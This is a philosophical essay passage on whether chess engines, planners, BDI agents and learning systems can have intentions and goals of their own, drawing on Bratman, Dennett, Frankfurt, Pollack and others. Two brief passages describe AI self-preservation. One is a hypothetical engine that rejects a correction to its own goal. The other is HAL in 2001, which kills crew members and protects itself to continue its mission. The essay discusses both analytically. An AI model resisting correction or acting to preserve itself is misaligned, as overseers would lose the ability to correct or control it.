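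The moves-left prediction changed how the engine scored moves but did not commit it to anything. If someone erased the search tree after each move, the engine would still prefer the shorter win, because that preference comes from the network and the settings. Developers can also adjust this preference like any other part of the scoring. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30 raised the default threshold for using the moves-left prediction from 0 to 0.8.

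The program in the restaurant game depends on its scoring in the same way. It goes straight to a restaurant because each move has a small penalty and γ makes a later reward worth less. With no penalty and a γ of 1, every square from which it could reach a restaurant would be worth 30, and it could wander indefinitely without lowering its expected reward.

Once the engine had found a mating line, storing it and playing it out would also have stopped the shuffling. But in many won endgames the engine has only a high score and no complete line to store. Rewarding faster wins works in those positions too.

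### Repairing a plan

An engine can change its principal variation at every turn without inconveniencing anyone, because nobody else depends on it. People often do depend on a delivery plan. Suppose a planning program has decided that van 1 will load a parcel, drive over the bridge to the office and unload it there. The bridge then closes. The program could still send van 1 by the ring road in four steps: load, drive to the ring road, drive to the office, unload. If van 2 is also free, it could do the same job in four steps. A program that searches from scratch for the shortest plan may return either plan.

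One simple measure of the change is the number of steps removed from the old plan plus the number added to it. Keeping van 1 removes one step and adds two, so the difference is 3. Switching to van 2 removes all three old steps and adds four, so the difference is 7. Dividing by the total number of steps in the old and new plans, which is 7 in both cases, gives about 0.43 for keeping van 1 and 1 for switching. A result of 0 would mean the plan had not changed.

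Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that they borrowed the word "stability" from control theory to describe this similarity. They compared replanning from scratch with repairing the existing plan, using a method based on the LPG planner. Repair kept plans more stable and could also produce them more efficiently. PLANEX had already used a form of repair when it used STRIPS to find a way back to some point in Shakey's original plan.

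Keeping to a plan is useful when other people or programs depend on it. If workers have already put a ramp up to van 1, switching to van 2 means moving the ramp, and van 2 may be needed for another delivery. A search for the shortest plan doesn't account for these effects unless someone includes them in the problem. The drawback therefore comes partly from searching afresh and partly from leaving something out of the score, as it did with the endgames.

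However, a programmer can make stability part of the search's objective. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents what it claims is the first method that guarantees a repaired plan as close as possible to the original. The method translates the repair problem into another planning problem, which a planner can solve by searching. Such a program searches as much as it needs to, but its old plan directly affects the result. Without that plan, the search would not favour keeping van 1.

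This gives the program one part of commitment, because its earlier choice counts in favour of the same choice now, but not the part that saves deliberation. The number of changed steps is also an imperfect measure of commitment. Switching vans may change every step of the plan without bothering the person waiting for the parcel, while postponing one step until tomorrow could break a promise to her.

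### Programs built to commit

*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) programs keep separate records of their beliefs, their goals, and the plans they have committed to. The 1988 design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, which filters out options that conflict with adopted plans, belongs to this family. An *override* lets through conflicting options that seem important enough at first sight, so that the program can compare them with its existing plans.

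Suppose an office robot is carrying a parcel to room 4. Someone at the other end of the building asks it to collect a cup straight away. The request conflicts with the delivery, so the robot discards it without working out whether the cup would be worth the detour. A request to pick up an envelope in room 4 passes the filter, and the robot considers it. A fire alarm triggers the override, so the robot reconsiders the delivery itself.

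Rao and Georgeff distinguished BDI programs by when they drop an intention. A *blindly committed* program keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* one also gives up if it no longer believes success is possible. An *open-minded* one keeps the intention only as long as the result remains one of its goals. If the recipient cancelled her order, an open-minded robot could drop the delivery along with the goal, while a single-minded one would still take the parcel to room 4.

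Researchers used a simulation called Tileworld to test whether such commitments help. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described it in 1990 in *Introducing the Tileworld*. An agent moves around a grid, takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how the agent decides when to think again.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simplified version of Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. How well an agent did depended on how committed it was to its plans, how quickly the world changed, how much the agent knew about it and how reliably its actions worked. A cautious agent can waste time checking plans that are still good, and a bold one can keep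 walking towards a hole that has disappeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended these tests in a richer Tileworld. She changed it because agents in the original version had very little to deliberate about. Agents now used fuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more points if a tile's shape matched the hole. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. Each run lasted 80,000 ticks, one tick being the time an agent needs to move one square.

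More committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the rates using the *t* statistic, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A positive value means the more committed agent did better, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

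| Rate of change | t |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The t statistic measures how reliable the advantage was, not its size, and Pollack called the difference "not enormous". But the difference in scores also grew at first and then shrank as the world changed faster. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent usually has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, filtering saves more time, but each missed opportunity matters more because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly every task.

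When an agent in Tileworld searches afresh at every step, a hole may vanish while it is evaluating its options, and even perfect scoring of outcomes would not prevent this. A chess position doesn't change while an engine searches, although the engine's clock runs down, and the restaurants stayed where they were during the pauses. This difference may be why commitment helps an agent in Tileworld but made people slower in the restaurant game.

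### Does protecting a plan amount to intending it?

Storing a plan, protecting it from conflicts and prompting the steps it requires are not enough for intention. A calendar app can block double bookings and remind its owner to buy a ticket before an evening at the theatre, but the app doesn't intend to go to the theatre.

The Tileworld agent moves because of its plans, works out the steps they require and changes them when it learns something relevant. If its plan were erased halfway to a hole, it would consider every option again and might turn towards a different hole, whereas erasing a chess engine's principal variation normally doesn't change the move it chooses. If intentions are the states that play the role Bratman describes, the agent has something close to a simple intention to fill the hole it is heading for.

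Pollack chose how committed each agent would be by selecting one of 14 settings. A sceptic could object that real commitment has to be up to the agent, but people don't choose most of their habits of reconsidering either, and circumstances can change how strongly they persist. In the restaurant game, a short pause made players persist less often. The players presumably had intentions with or without the pause, even though the experimenters had controlled how easily they gave them up.

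Self-binding is a clearer difference. A filter protects a plan against new options, but nothing in its design would lead a program to prefer a path that rules out the alternatives in advance. The program may simply not need to. Ulysses asked to be tied up because he expected to give in to the Sirens, and a program with a reliable filter has no such weakness. Still, he could think about his own resolve and take steps to protect it, which the Tileworld agent cannot do. But if intention required this ability, many small children would not qualify, just as they would not count as acting for reasons if that required reflection.

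The sceptic can also appeal to the norm of consistency. A person who knowingly breaks it is irrational, but if a faulty filter let the Tileworld agent adopt two incompatible plans, most people would say the program had a bug and expect the programmer to fix it. However, if the agent detected the clash and dropped one of the plans, it would be correcting itself by the same standard, and it would be less clear that the standard belonged only to the programmer.

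The filter therefore gives an agent much of the commitment that a chess engine lacks, though by limiting the search rather than through the search itself. The designer still chooses the goals. The Tileworld agent, for example, is committed to filling holes because Pollack decided that filling them would earn points.

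## What would make a goal the system's own

It seems natural to say that a program's goals belong to the people who built it. One way to examine this is to change a chess engine's goal and see how much else has to change.

### Reversing the evaluation

Suppose a programmer puts a minus sign in front of an engine's evaluation function and its checkmate scores, which engines usually assign separately, and clears the old scores from the transposition table. In the earlier alpha-beta example, the engine preferred move A, with replies worth 3 and 5, to move B, which had a reply worth 2. Assume B's only other reply is worth 4.

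After the change, A's replies score −3 and −5, and B's score −2 and −4. The search still assumes that the opponent will choose the lowest score, so A is worth −5 and B is worth −4, and the engine plays B. The engine now chooses moves that help it lose, but its search assumes that the opponent is also trying to lose, so against an ordinary opponent it will lose sooner than the search predicts.

Pruning and iterative deepening work exactly as they did before the reversal, so the search itself is not biased toward winning or losing. The reversal shows that the engine's goal consists of a few scoring rules that the rest of the program uses and cannot alter, but it does not show that winning was only ever the programmer's goal. If a neurosurgeon could reverse a woman's desire to win at chess, she would start losing on purpose, and this would not show that she had never wanted to win.

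AlphaZero would be slightly harder to reverse, because its network also gives each move a probability that guides the search, and putting a minus sign on the evaluations doesn't change those probabilities. Suppose the network gives a winning move a probability of 0.9 and a losing move 0.01, and evaluates the resulting positions at 0.5 and −0.5. The minus sign changes these evaluations to −0.5 and 0.5. If c is 1.5, as before, and an untried move counts as having an average of 0, the first five simulations follow the winning move. Its selection score has then fallen to 0.003, while the losing move's is 0.034, so the sixth simulation tries the losing move and gets an evaluation of 0.5. More than nine-tenths of 800 simulations end up following the losing move, so AlphaZero's training delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it.

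Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what would make a goal a system's own. The table applies them to three machines and, for comparison, a dog.

| What makes the goal the system's own | STRIPS | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | A dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: the system learned to act as it does because this served the goal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Endorsement: the system can consider the goal and stand behind it | no | no | no | no |
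| Self-maintenance: the goal arises from what the system must do to keep itself going | no | no | no | yes |
| Responsibility: the system can answer for what it values and refuse what it is told | no | no | no | no |

### Learning

Butlin ties having a goal to a history of learning or selection, starting from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet by chance and likes the taste. It then learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, this history makes the pecking an action, governed by something like the thought that there is a red pellet ahead.

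Butlin thinks this standard is too weak, because it would count AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label pictures, as an agent. AlexNet learned to produce the label "panda" when it was in an internal state associated with pictures of pandas. But during its training, someone supplied the correct label after each picture, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. It therefore could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

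Reinforcement learning makes this possible. Suppose a program in a video game can pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points. A method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the program has just found, in proportion to

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

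where R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) the estimate for the best action in the next state. If the program already values opening the door at 10, values picking up the key at 0 and has a γ of 0.9, this comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for picking up the key rises, and the program comes to pick it up because of what it can do afterwards. In Butlin's view, we can then explain what the whole system does by what it achieves over the course of a game, and this is what it is for the system to have a goal.

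Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, since it involves no learning, which excludes STRIPS and Deep Blue. Deep Blue still wouldn't have qualified if IBM had automatically tuned its scoring to match the moves of chess masters, because the training, like AlexNet's, would have supplied a correct answer for each position separately. AlphaZero qualifies because it learned from games in which its own moves affected the positions it faced next. Its network no longer changed during matches, but on this view a system that has stopped learning is still an agent if its past learning explains what it does.

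If a goal comes from a system's history, as this account holds, a trained AlphaZero with its evaluations reversed still has the goal of winning but has begun to fail at it. Deep Blue has no such history, so the same reversal only gives it a different task.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, sets a weaker requirement. An agent must own the mechanism that produces its action, but need not own its reasons. He argues that an agent can come to own this mechanism only by learning. His example is *projective simulation*, a reinforcement learning model in which a signal leads through a network to a response, with probabilities that change as some responses are rewarded.

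In a game called invasion, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model has to move the same way to block it. The model responds at random at first, but after earning rewards for blocking, it usually moves in the arrow's direction. Räz compares this model with one its designers wired to follow the arrows from the start. The wired model blocks every attack, but he denies it even rudimentary agency because the designers settled everything it does. A model that always responds at random blocks half the attacks and is not an agent either. The learning model's probabilities of moving left or right are up to the model in the sense that they come from neither the designers nor chance.

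After 250 rounds, the attacker starts showing arrows that point the wrong way. The wired model would now fail every time, while the learning model gradually adapts. Versions that forget faster recover sooner, but they never block as reliably as the slower-forgetting versions did before the change.

The learning model finds a new way to block when the old one fails, but this doesn't show that it has made blocking its own goal, because it receives only an arrow and a reward. If the attacker had kept showing honest arrows and the experimenter had started rewarding the model for letting the attacker through, the same responses to the same arrows would have earned rewards, and the model would have learned exactly the same thing. Nothing in the model distinguishes stopping the attacker from helping it. The model has learned how to get rewards, but someone else still decides what earns them. Räz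 acknowledges that designers still choose the structure of the basic model and its learning rule, and he makes both more flexible in later versions.

The main objection to learning accounts is that they make ownership depend on the past. Suppose engineers trained a second network to copy AlphaZero's outputs and ran the same search with it. The two programs would play the same moves for what look like the same reasons, but on these accounts only the first would have a goal. Butlin accepts this. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Dennett asked why learning should matter more than evolution or design, and Butlin's answer is mainly that otherwise thermostats and some plants would count. That is a reason to add a further condition, but it doesn't show that the condition has to be learning.

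Butlin also says that his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So AlphaZero could have a goal of its own in his sense without meeting the standard people apply when they deny that it wants to win.

### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts who both want the drug and will take it. One also wants to be free of the craving, and when it moves her, she feels defeated by something other than herself. The other is glad to have the craving and would renew it if it faded. Both have the same desire, but only the second identifies with it. A *second-order volition*, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you. A *wanton* has desires but no second-order volitions. It may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its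 desires prevails.

A chess engine would be even less than a wanton if wantons need desires. But a programmer could give it something that looks like a view about its own goal. Suppose the engine can model changes to its own program as well as chess moves, and can accept or reject the minus sign that would reverse its scoring. It calculates that it would win 60 per cent of its games without the minus sign and almost none with it. It scores winning highly, so it rejects the change.

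Search alone would then be enough to make the engine protect its goal. But it would have judged the goal of winning only by how well each choice serves winning. If the minus sign were already in place, it would reject the correction in the same way. A player deciding whether to keep caring so much about chess can consider the friends she never sees or how she feels after a tournament, while the engine has only winning to consider.

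Frankfurt counted all non-human animals, and very young children, as wantons, but he still thought they could act. His later paper *The Problem of Action* contrasts a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs a boy is moving by strings. The first spider guides its own movements, although it presumably has no opinion of its desires. Frankfurt's work therefore offers two standards, and an animal can meet the lower one, guiding its own movement, without meeting the higher one, identifying with what moves it.

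The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker set a similarly high standard for any intention. Berkich reconstructs her 1981 argument in *Machine Intentions* (2018). For Baker, to intend to do something is to think and endorse "I shall do it". This thought requires a first-person perspective, in which one can conceive of one's thoughts as one's own. She argued that no amount of third-person information about a machine would give it that perspective, and that computers therefore cannot act.

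Berkich replies that the requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree". He has to represent himself to do this, but he can do it without self-reflection. Baker herself later distinguished a *rudimentary* first-person perspective from a *robust* one. In her example, a dog wants a bone, knows where it buried the bone and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

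Gary Watson raised a different difficulty in 1975, which concerns people who clearly do reflect. A second-order desire is just another desire. If a craving for a drug can be alien to someone, so can her wish to be rid of the craving, for example when she has absorbed that wish from a parent whose values she would reject on reflection. Adding a third desire that approves of the second doesn't help, because the third could be alien too. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, which settles the question at every higher level, but then the desire is her own because of that commitment rather than because of the hierarchy of desires.

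### Self-maintenance

A bacterium swims towards sugar without reflecting on anything, but it would fall apart if it failed to find food. Some philosophers think this is what makes finding food its own goal. The idea owes much to Hans Jonas, who wrote in the 1960s that the identity of an artifact is only "loaned to its subject". People decide what counts as the same clock and what it is for, whereas an organism continually rebuilds itself from new material, so its continued existence depends on what it does.

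*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the active source of some of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by norms that come from itself. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second condition, because the warmth serves the kitten's needs but the mother provides it. Tremors in a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third. The person is an individual and the movements come from her body, but no norm of hers regulates them. A bacterium swimming up a gradient of nutrients meets all three conditions.

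Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that staying alive is too crude a norm by itself, since an organism is either alive or dead. To do better or worse, an organism must also detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and change course in time, as a bacterium does when sugar runs low.

Deep Blue fails the first condition because whoever describes it decides whether the name means the program, the processors or the whole cabinet. It also fails the third, because losing a game made no difference to its continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that robots usually count as agents only because their parts hold together and they do something an observer finds useful, which would cover Shakey too. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger looks more promising. But unlike a starved bacterium, a vacuum cleaner that runs out of power on the way will work again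 when someone plugs it in months later.

AlphaZero is more interesting during training than in a match because a tendency to play a certain move lasted only if the move kept doing well, which is something like a struggle to persist. But the network did not produce or repair itself, and once DeepMind had saved its weights to a disk, they would have lasted even if it never won again.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that agency is not restricted to living things, although Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still describes it as a form of organisation that runs from the simplest cells to humans. Others have held that metabolism is essential to life, and some that life is essential to mind. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, examined the claim about metabolism and life in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), where she distinguished three senses of "metabolism". The weakest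 requires little more than dependence on energy, and would let purely virtual creatures count as alive. The second might admit some robots that have no biochemistry. The third requires a system to budget its energy through exchanges of some complexity, which excludes virtual creatures. Anyone who argues that machines cannot have goals because they do not metabolise therefore has to specify which sense they mean. Boden also thought it would take a further argument to show that life is strictly necessary for mind.

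Even in organisms, many goals have little to do with survival. A hunger striker pursues a goal of her own that may kill her, and winning at chess rarely helps anyone survive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, such as psychological or cultural ones. A chess habit, for example, might sustain itself by bringing the player friends and a reputation that keep her playing. Allowing such norms makes the account more plausible for people but weakens the reason for starting from metabolism. If a pattern of activity can generate its own norms by sustaining itself, we need a further reason to say that the pattern must run in a body.

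### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland ended a 1979 paper by saying that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He explained part of what he meant to Costas Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). Both computers and people can follow rules they are given, but people can choose not to. A computer's operating system can stop another program from running, but the machine cannot refuse to run whichever well-formed program has the highest priority.

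Haugeland anticipated the reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule. He called this "absurd, and even vile". In his view, she is taking responsibility for what she values and deciding who she is. In his essay *Rage against the machine*, Alva Noë similarly says that to think is to resist, and that no machine does so.

Calling the reply vile doesn't answer it. A person who refuses an order cannot also refuse to be moved by whatever finally made her refuse, so in one sense she too has a highest priority. Haugeland's account of science describes the difference better. To be a scientist, a person has to care whether her theory agrees with her observations. After long failure, she may also have to consider giving up the whole theory.

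We can apply both kinds of responsibility to chess. Suppose a faulty update makes an engine lose a hundred games in a row. The engine can't treat the losses as a problem with its play, so it keeps choosing the move with the highest score, and a person has to notice the losses and find the fault. Engineers could write a better program that monitored its results and looked for its own mistakes. The deeper kind of responsibility would involve asking whether chess is worth playing at all, which checking for wins does not do.

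Few goals meet this standard. Haugeland thought that taking responsibility was distinctively human. Yet when a dog gets up from a hot pavement after its owner has told it to stay, most people would say that the dog wants to get off the pavement and that this desire is its own. The dog gives a damn about its paws, even though it isn't answerable for what it values.

Boden's objection to machine goals is about something closer to this simpler kind of caring. In *Robot says*, an essay for Aeon, she argued that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as writing that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". *Meh bots* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities replying to a lecture of hers, agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation,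 but found no convincing explanation in the lecture of why one couldn't. Harvey (2024) argues that computers lack motivation because engineers have framed the problems of AI in a way that led them to build tools for people to use. If so, the lack reflects the machines people have chosen to build. Epoché Magazine (2023) concluded from Haugeland's own ideas that, with enough time, "we might make computers give a damn".

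### Goals that parents and evolution supply

Several of these accounts rest on a simpler idea, that a machine's goals cannot be its own because somebody put them there. Berkich describes the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when the machine surprises the designer. He illustrates the conception of programming behind this view with a wind-up toy car that comes with notched plastic disks. Whoever cuts the notches determines the car's route.

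But people did not choose their first goals either. They inherited hunger and a fear of falling through evolution, and got much of the rest from their parents and teachers. Dennett made this point with a story about someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until 2401. She builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make its own plans, and it may form alliances with other robots or pursue projects she would not have approved. If its goals are still only hers, by the same reasoning ours belong to our genes, since natural selection built us in ways that preserved those genes.

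A goal can become one's own even if someone else deliberately instilled it. László Polgár decided before his daughters were born to raise them as prodigies, and he and his wife trained them in chess from early childhood. Judit, the youngest, became the strongest woman player in history, and it would be odd to say that only her father was trying to win her games. The sleeper has a definite purpose for her robot, whereas genes have no purposes that we could have borrowed, but this difference does not by itself show that the robot's goals are not its own. Anyone who thinks that winning was Judit Polgár's goal but never Deep Blue's has to point to some other difference.

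She could give up the goal, and did when she retired from competitive chess in 2014. A machine that learns can also revise a great deal, as Alan Turing anticipated when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He noted that the machine's rules for learning would stay the same while other rules changed, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Training changed how AlphaZero evaluated positions, but not its goal of winning. People can't revise everything either. Nobody can decide to stop minding pain, and a person who gives up one goal does so in light of others that she keeps. So a system with a single goal has no basis for revising it, however flexible its program.

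The goal also affected much more of her life than her choice of moves. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that goals shape how people and animals represent the world. Someone who wants to cross a busy road attends to the crossing and its signal. If she wants a taxi instead, she attends to which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. In standard reinforcement learning, designers specify the description of the situation and the reward separately. A chess program might receive a description of the board and a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because the two are separate, a minus sign is enough to reverse a chess engine's goal. If Amir and colleagues are right about people, no equally small change could reverse a person's goal, because she would still be attending to what mattered for the old one.

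Breadth of this kind is a poor test of whether a goal is one's own, though it explains why some goals are hard to remove. A cult can give someone a goal that reorganises her whole life, and she may later disown it. A passing wish for a biscuit is plainly hers even though it affects almost nothing else.

Finally, she had something at stake, since a loss could cost her prize money or spoil her week. Deep Blue was no worse off after losing a game to Kasparov than after winning one. Engineers could delete any program that lost, but this would give the program stakes only if deletion were bad for it, and whether anything can be bad for a program is part of the dispute. The self-maintenance account explains how things can be bad for an organism without appealing to feeling. On that account, Dennett's robot might also have stakes if it had to keep repairing itself to stay in working order. Those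 stakes would be real even though the sleeper had designed the robot to have them.

Of the three differences, stakes and the capacity to revise a goal matter more than breadth, and neither depends on where the goal came from. A system can also have one without the other. The bacterium has a stake in finding sugar but cannot revise that goal, while a program with several aims might revise one of them in light of the others with nothing at stake.

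### Carrying out someone else's goal

An intention may not require a goal of one's own. A courier may not care whether a parcel reaches the office. The goal is the sender's, but the courier intends to deliver the parcel and has a plan for doing so. If she learns that a bridge on her route has closed, she looks for another way. Bratman's norms apply to her plan just as they would if she were delivering a present to a friend.

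Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity a destination, and they mapped the ground ahead, compared possible routes and chose one. Nobody on Earth had given a rover the aim of passing to the left of a particular rock. Berkich regards this as forming an intention "of the crudest sort", but adds that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. STRIPS likewise derived the subgoal of having the parcel in the van, although a user supplied the goal of having it at the office.

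A defender of the ownership requirement can point out that the courier took on the sender's goal because she needs the wages, while the rover has no reason of its own. But suppose a hypnotist tells a man to open a window when he hears a bell, and the man does so without knowing why. He has no reason of his own for wanting the window open, yet if it is stuck, he looks for something to lever it with. It seems right to say that he intends to open it.

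If so, the third premise of the argument against search programs is too strong, because it requires ownership for every intention. Still, unlike the rover, the courier has other concerns to weigh against delivering the parcel, and these affect how she plans. She could decide that the delivery wasn't worth the wages, or stop on the way to help someone who had fallen.

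## Whether a system with a single task can have intentions

Unlike the courier, Deep Blue could not have interrupted its task for anything, because its program covered only chess. A system this narrow might still have intentions about its one task, or it might be too narrow to have any. Dennett discussed a closely related question in an essay about a murder in a film.

### Who beat Kasparov?

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer called HAL kills all but one of the crew. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), published in the collection *HAL's Legacy* as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), Dennett asked whether a computer could be guilty of murder. English and American law requires a murderer to have a guilty mind, but this can consist of a purpose and some beliefs, without any feeling of guilt. Dennett thought that many programs already had purposes and beliefs of this kind,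 and his main example was Deep Blue.

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, who went on to win the match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a pawn far from the action. According to Dennett, neither the grandmasters watching nor Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main designer, would have dared to consider this. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the win because Hsu did not find the winning moves. People may congratulate Hsu and IBM too, just as they might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents, who did not win his games for him.

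The two men most closely involved, however, emphasized the people behind the machine. In *The chess master and the computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov called his later defeat "a human achievement by the members of the IBM team" and compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock. Hsu wrote that the contest was between "man as a performer and man as a toolmaker", as quoted in *A not-so-frivolous effort to win a mere game* (2002), a Los Angeles Times review of his book. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalled the time "when we actually tried to beat Kasparov", which suggests that he thought of the aim as the team's. The team and its machine might also share the credit. A 2009 article by F. Allan Hanson, according to its abstract on PhilArchive, discusses theories that attribute actions to composite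 subjects.

These answers are compatible if finding the moves and wanting to win were separate contributions. When a dog digs up a truffle, the dog has found it, even though only the owner wants to sell it. The alarm clock is a poor comparison because its owner knows in advance when it will ring, whereas nobody at IBM knew that Deep Blue would take the pawn. Dennett therefore seems right about who found the moves. But the fact that Deep Blue found a move doesn't show that it intended the move in advance.

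### Beyond the chessboard

It is harder to blame Deep Blue than to credit it. Dennett says that cheating is the only wrong an agent restricted to chess could commit, and that it is "literally unthinkable" to such a machine. Anyone who suspected cheating in one of its games would suspect its operators. Within chess, Dennett finds it "hard to see what is missing" from the machine's beliefs and desires.

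A human grandmaster, he writes, might secretly throw a game to save a life, to avoid humiliating someone she loves or to keep a promise, and people might blame her if she failed to. Before Deep Blue could face such a choice, it would need much more information about the world, and it would have to manage many projects at once and watch for bad habits in its own thinking. Deep Blue does avoid searching the same branch twice, but its designers fixed that policy, and the machine can't notice or criticise the settings that guide its search.

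Dennett uses the term *higher-order intentional system* for a system that has beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, and he holds that only such a system can be morally responsible. Intention may require less than responsibility, since small children intend to do things for which nobody would hold them fully responsible. We would therefore need a further argument to show that Deep Blue's narrowness also keeps it from having intentions.

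One such argument starts from Bratman's idea that intentions help people to fit their projects together.

1. Intentions do their work by coordinating several concerns over time.
2. A chess engine has only one concern, which is winning.
3. Therefore, nothing in a chess engine does the work of an intention.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge.

### Attack here, defend there

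In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs lacked an important feature of human thinking, which nearly always serves "a multiplicity of motives at the same time". Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that most programs seemed to pursue a single goal, but he thought this was largely because programmers had oversimplified the programs' goals. The chess programs he and his colleagues had written already took several goals into account, such as protecting pieces, controlling the centre and restricting the opponent's moves.

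These goals can conflict. Suppose an engine can use a rook either to strengthen an attack on the king or to defend a pawn. If it scores the stronger attack at 80 centipawns and the pawn at 100, it will defend the pawn, other things being equal. But both goals affect its choice only as ways of winning. If a deeper search finds a forced mate that gives up the pawn, the pawn's value no longer affects the choice.

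Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, hold that people have several independent motives, so one cannot explain their behaviour by a single top-level goal from which all their other goals derive. A grandmaster who has promised to be home by six still has a reason to hurry after finding a forced mate. By this standard, the engine's attacking and defending are parts of one concern, so its subgoals do not refute the second premise.

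A programmer could easily give an engine a concern independent of winning. Simon saw no reason why a chess program could not consider further criteria, "even aesthetic ones". Suppose an engine adds a score for beauty to its percentage chance of winning. A sacrifice with a 95 per cent chance of winning and a beauty score of 5 totals 100, while a retreat with a 97 per cent chance and a beauty score of 0 totals 97. The engine therefore plays the sacrifice, although the retreat is more likely to win. But it still searches afresh on each turn, so the second concern has not given it intentions.

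Counting a system's concerns is also hard. Simon describes a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef, obtained legally, with a knife and fork. We could say he has one goal, satisfying his hunger, and meets it within certain restrictions. Simon thinks we could equally well say his goal is to dine in his dinner jacket. It would be odd if our choice of description determined whether the gentleman had intentions.

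### Keeping time for the endgame

The clock imposes a different kind of constraint, because time spent on one move is not available for later ones. Suppose an engine has ten minutes left and expects to play twenty more moves. If it divides the time equally, it has 30 seconds for each move. If it spends 90 seconds on the next move, it has 510 seconds left for the other 19, or just under 27 seconds each.

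Dennett remarks that Deep Blue already had to "keep one eye" on the clock. Running out of time matters only because it loses the game, but the clock still creates a problem of coordination over time, even for a player who cares only about winning.

A human player might decide at move 20 to save five minutes for the endgame. At move 25 she then stops thinking early, although she would probably have found a better move with more time. Her decision limits her reasoning now because of what she plans to do later, which is part of what Bratman expects of an intention. An engine that divides its remaining time equally among the moves ahead has no such commitment, because the division depends only on how much time is left now. But a programmer could make the engine reserve five minutes for the endgame. The engine would then have a simple commitment about its own thinking, even though its only task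 would still be to win.

### A person with one aim

Dennett ends his essay by asking what you would do if you believed the mission you had devoted your life to was more important than anything else. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL decides to protect itself and carry on with the mission alone. Whether or not this decision was moral, it would be strange to say that someone so devoted to a mission had no intentions.

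Suppose a woman is sailing alone around the world and, for as long as the voyage lasts, cares only about finishing it. Her sail has a small tear, and she decides to mend it on Tuesday, when she expects light winds. She has just enough thread for the job, so she doesn't use any on her torn jacket. She also chooses a course that will keep her away from busy shipping lanes while she works. All this serves the voyage, but she still needs her intention to guide these other choices, because her thread is limited and she can't mend the sail and watch for ships at the same time.

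A defender of the first premise could reply that nobody is so single-minded. The sailor will get cold without her jacket, and she would probably change course to rescue people from a sinking boat. Perhaps her intentions depend on these other concerns, even when she isn't thinking about them.

To test this, suppose that a head injury during the voyage has left her indifferent to everything except finishing. She would now mend the jacket only if the cold was slowing her down, and she would sail past the sinking boat. Her friends would be right to be alarmed, but she would still intend to mend the sail on Tuesday. She would still be saving the thread, and if Tuesday were windy, she would look for another day.

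The first premise is false because intentions coordinate activities that compete for limited time, materials or attention, and these activities can all serve the same concern.

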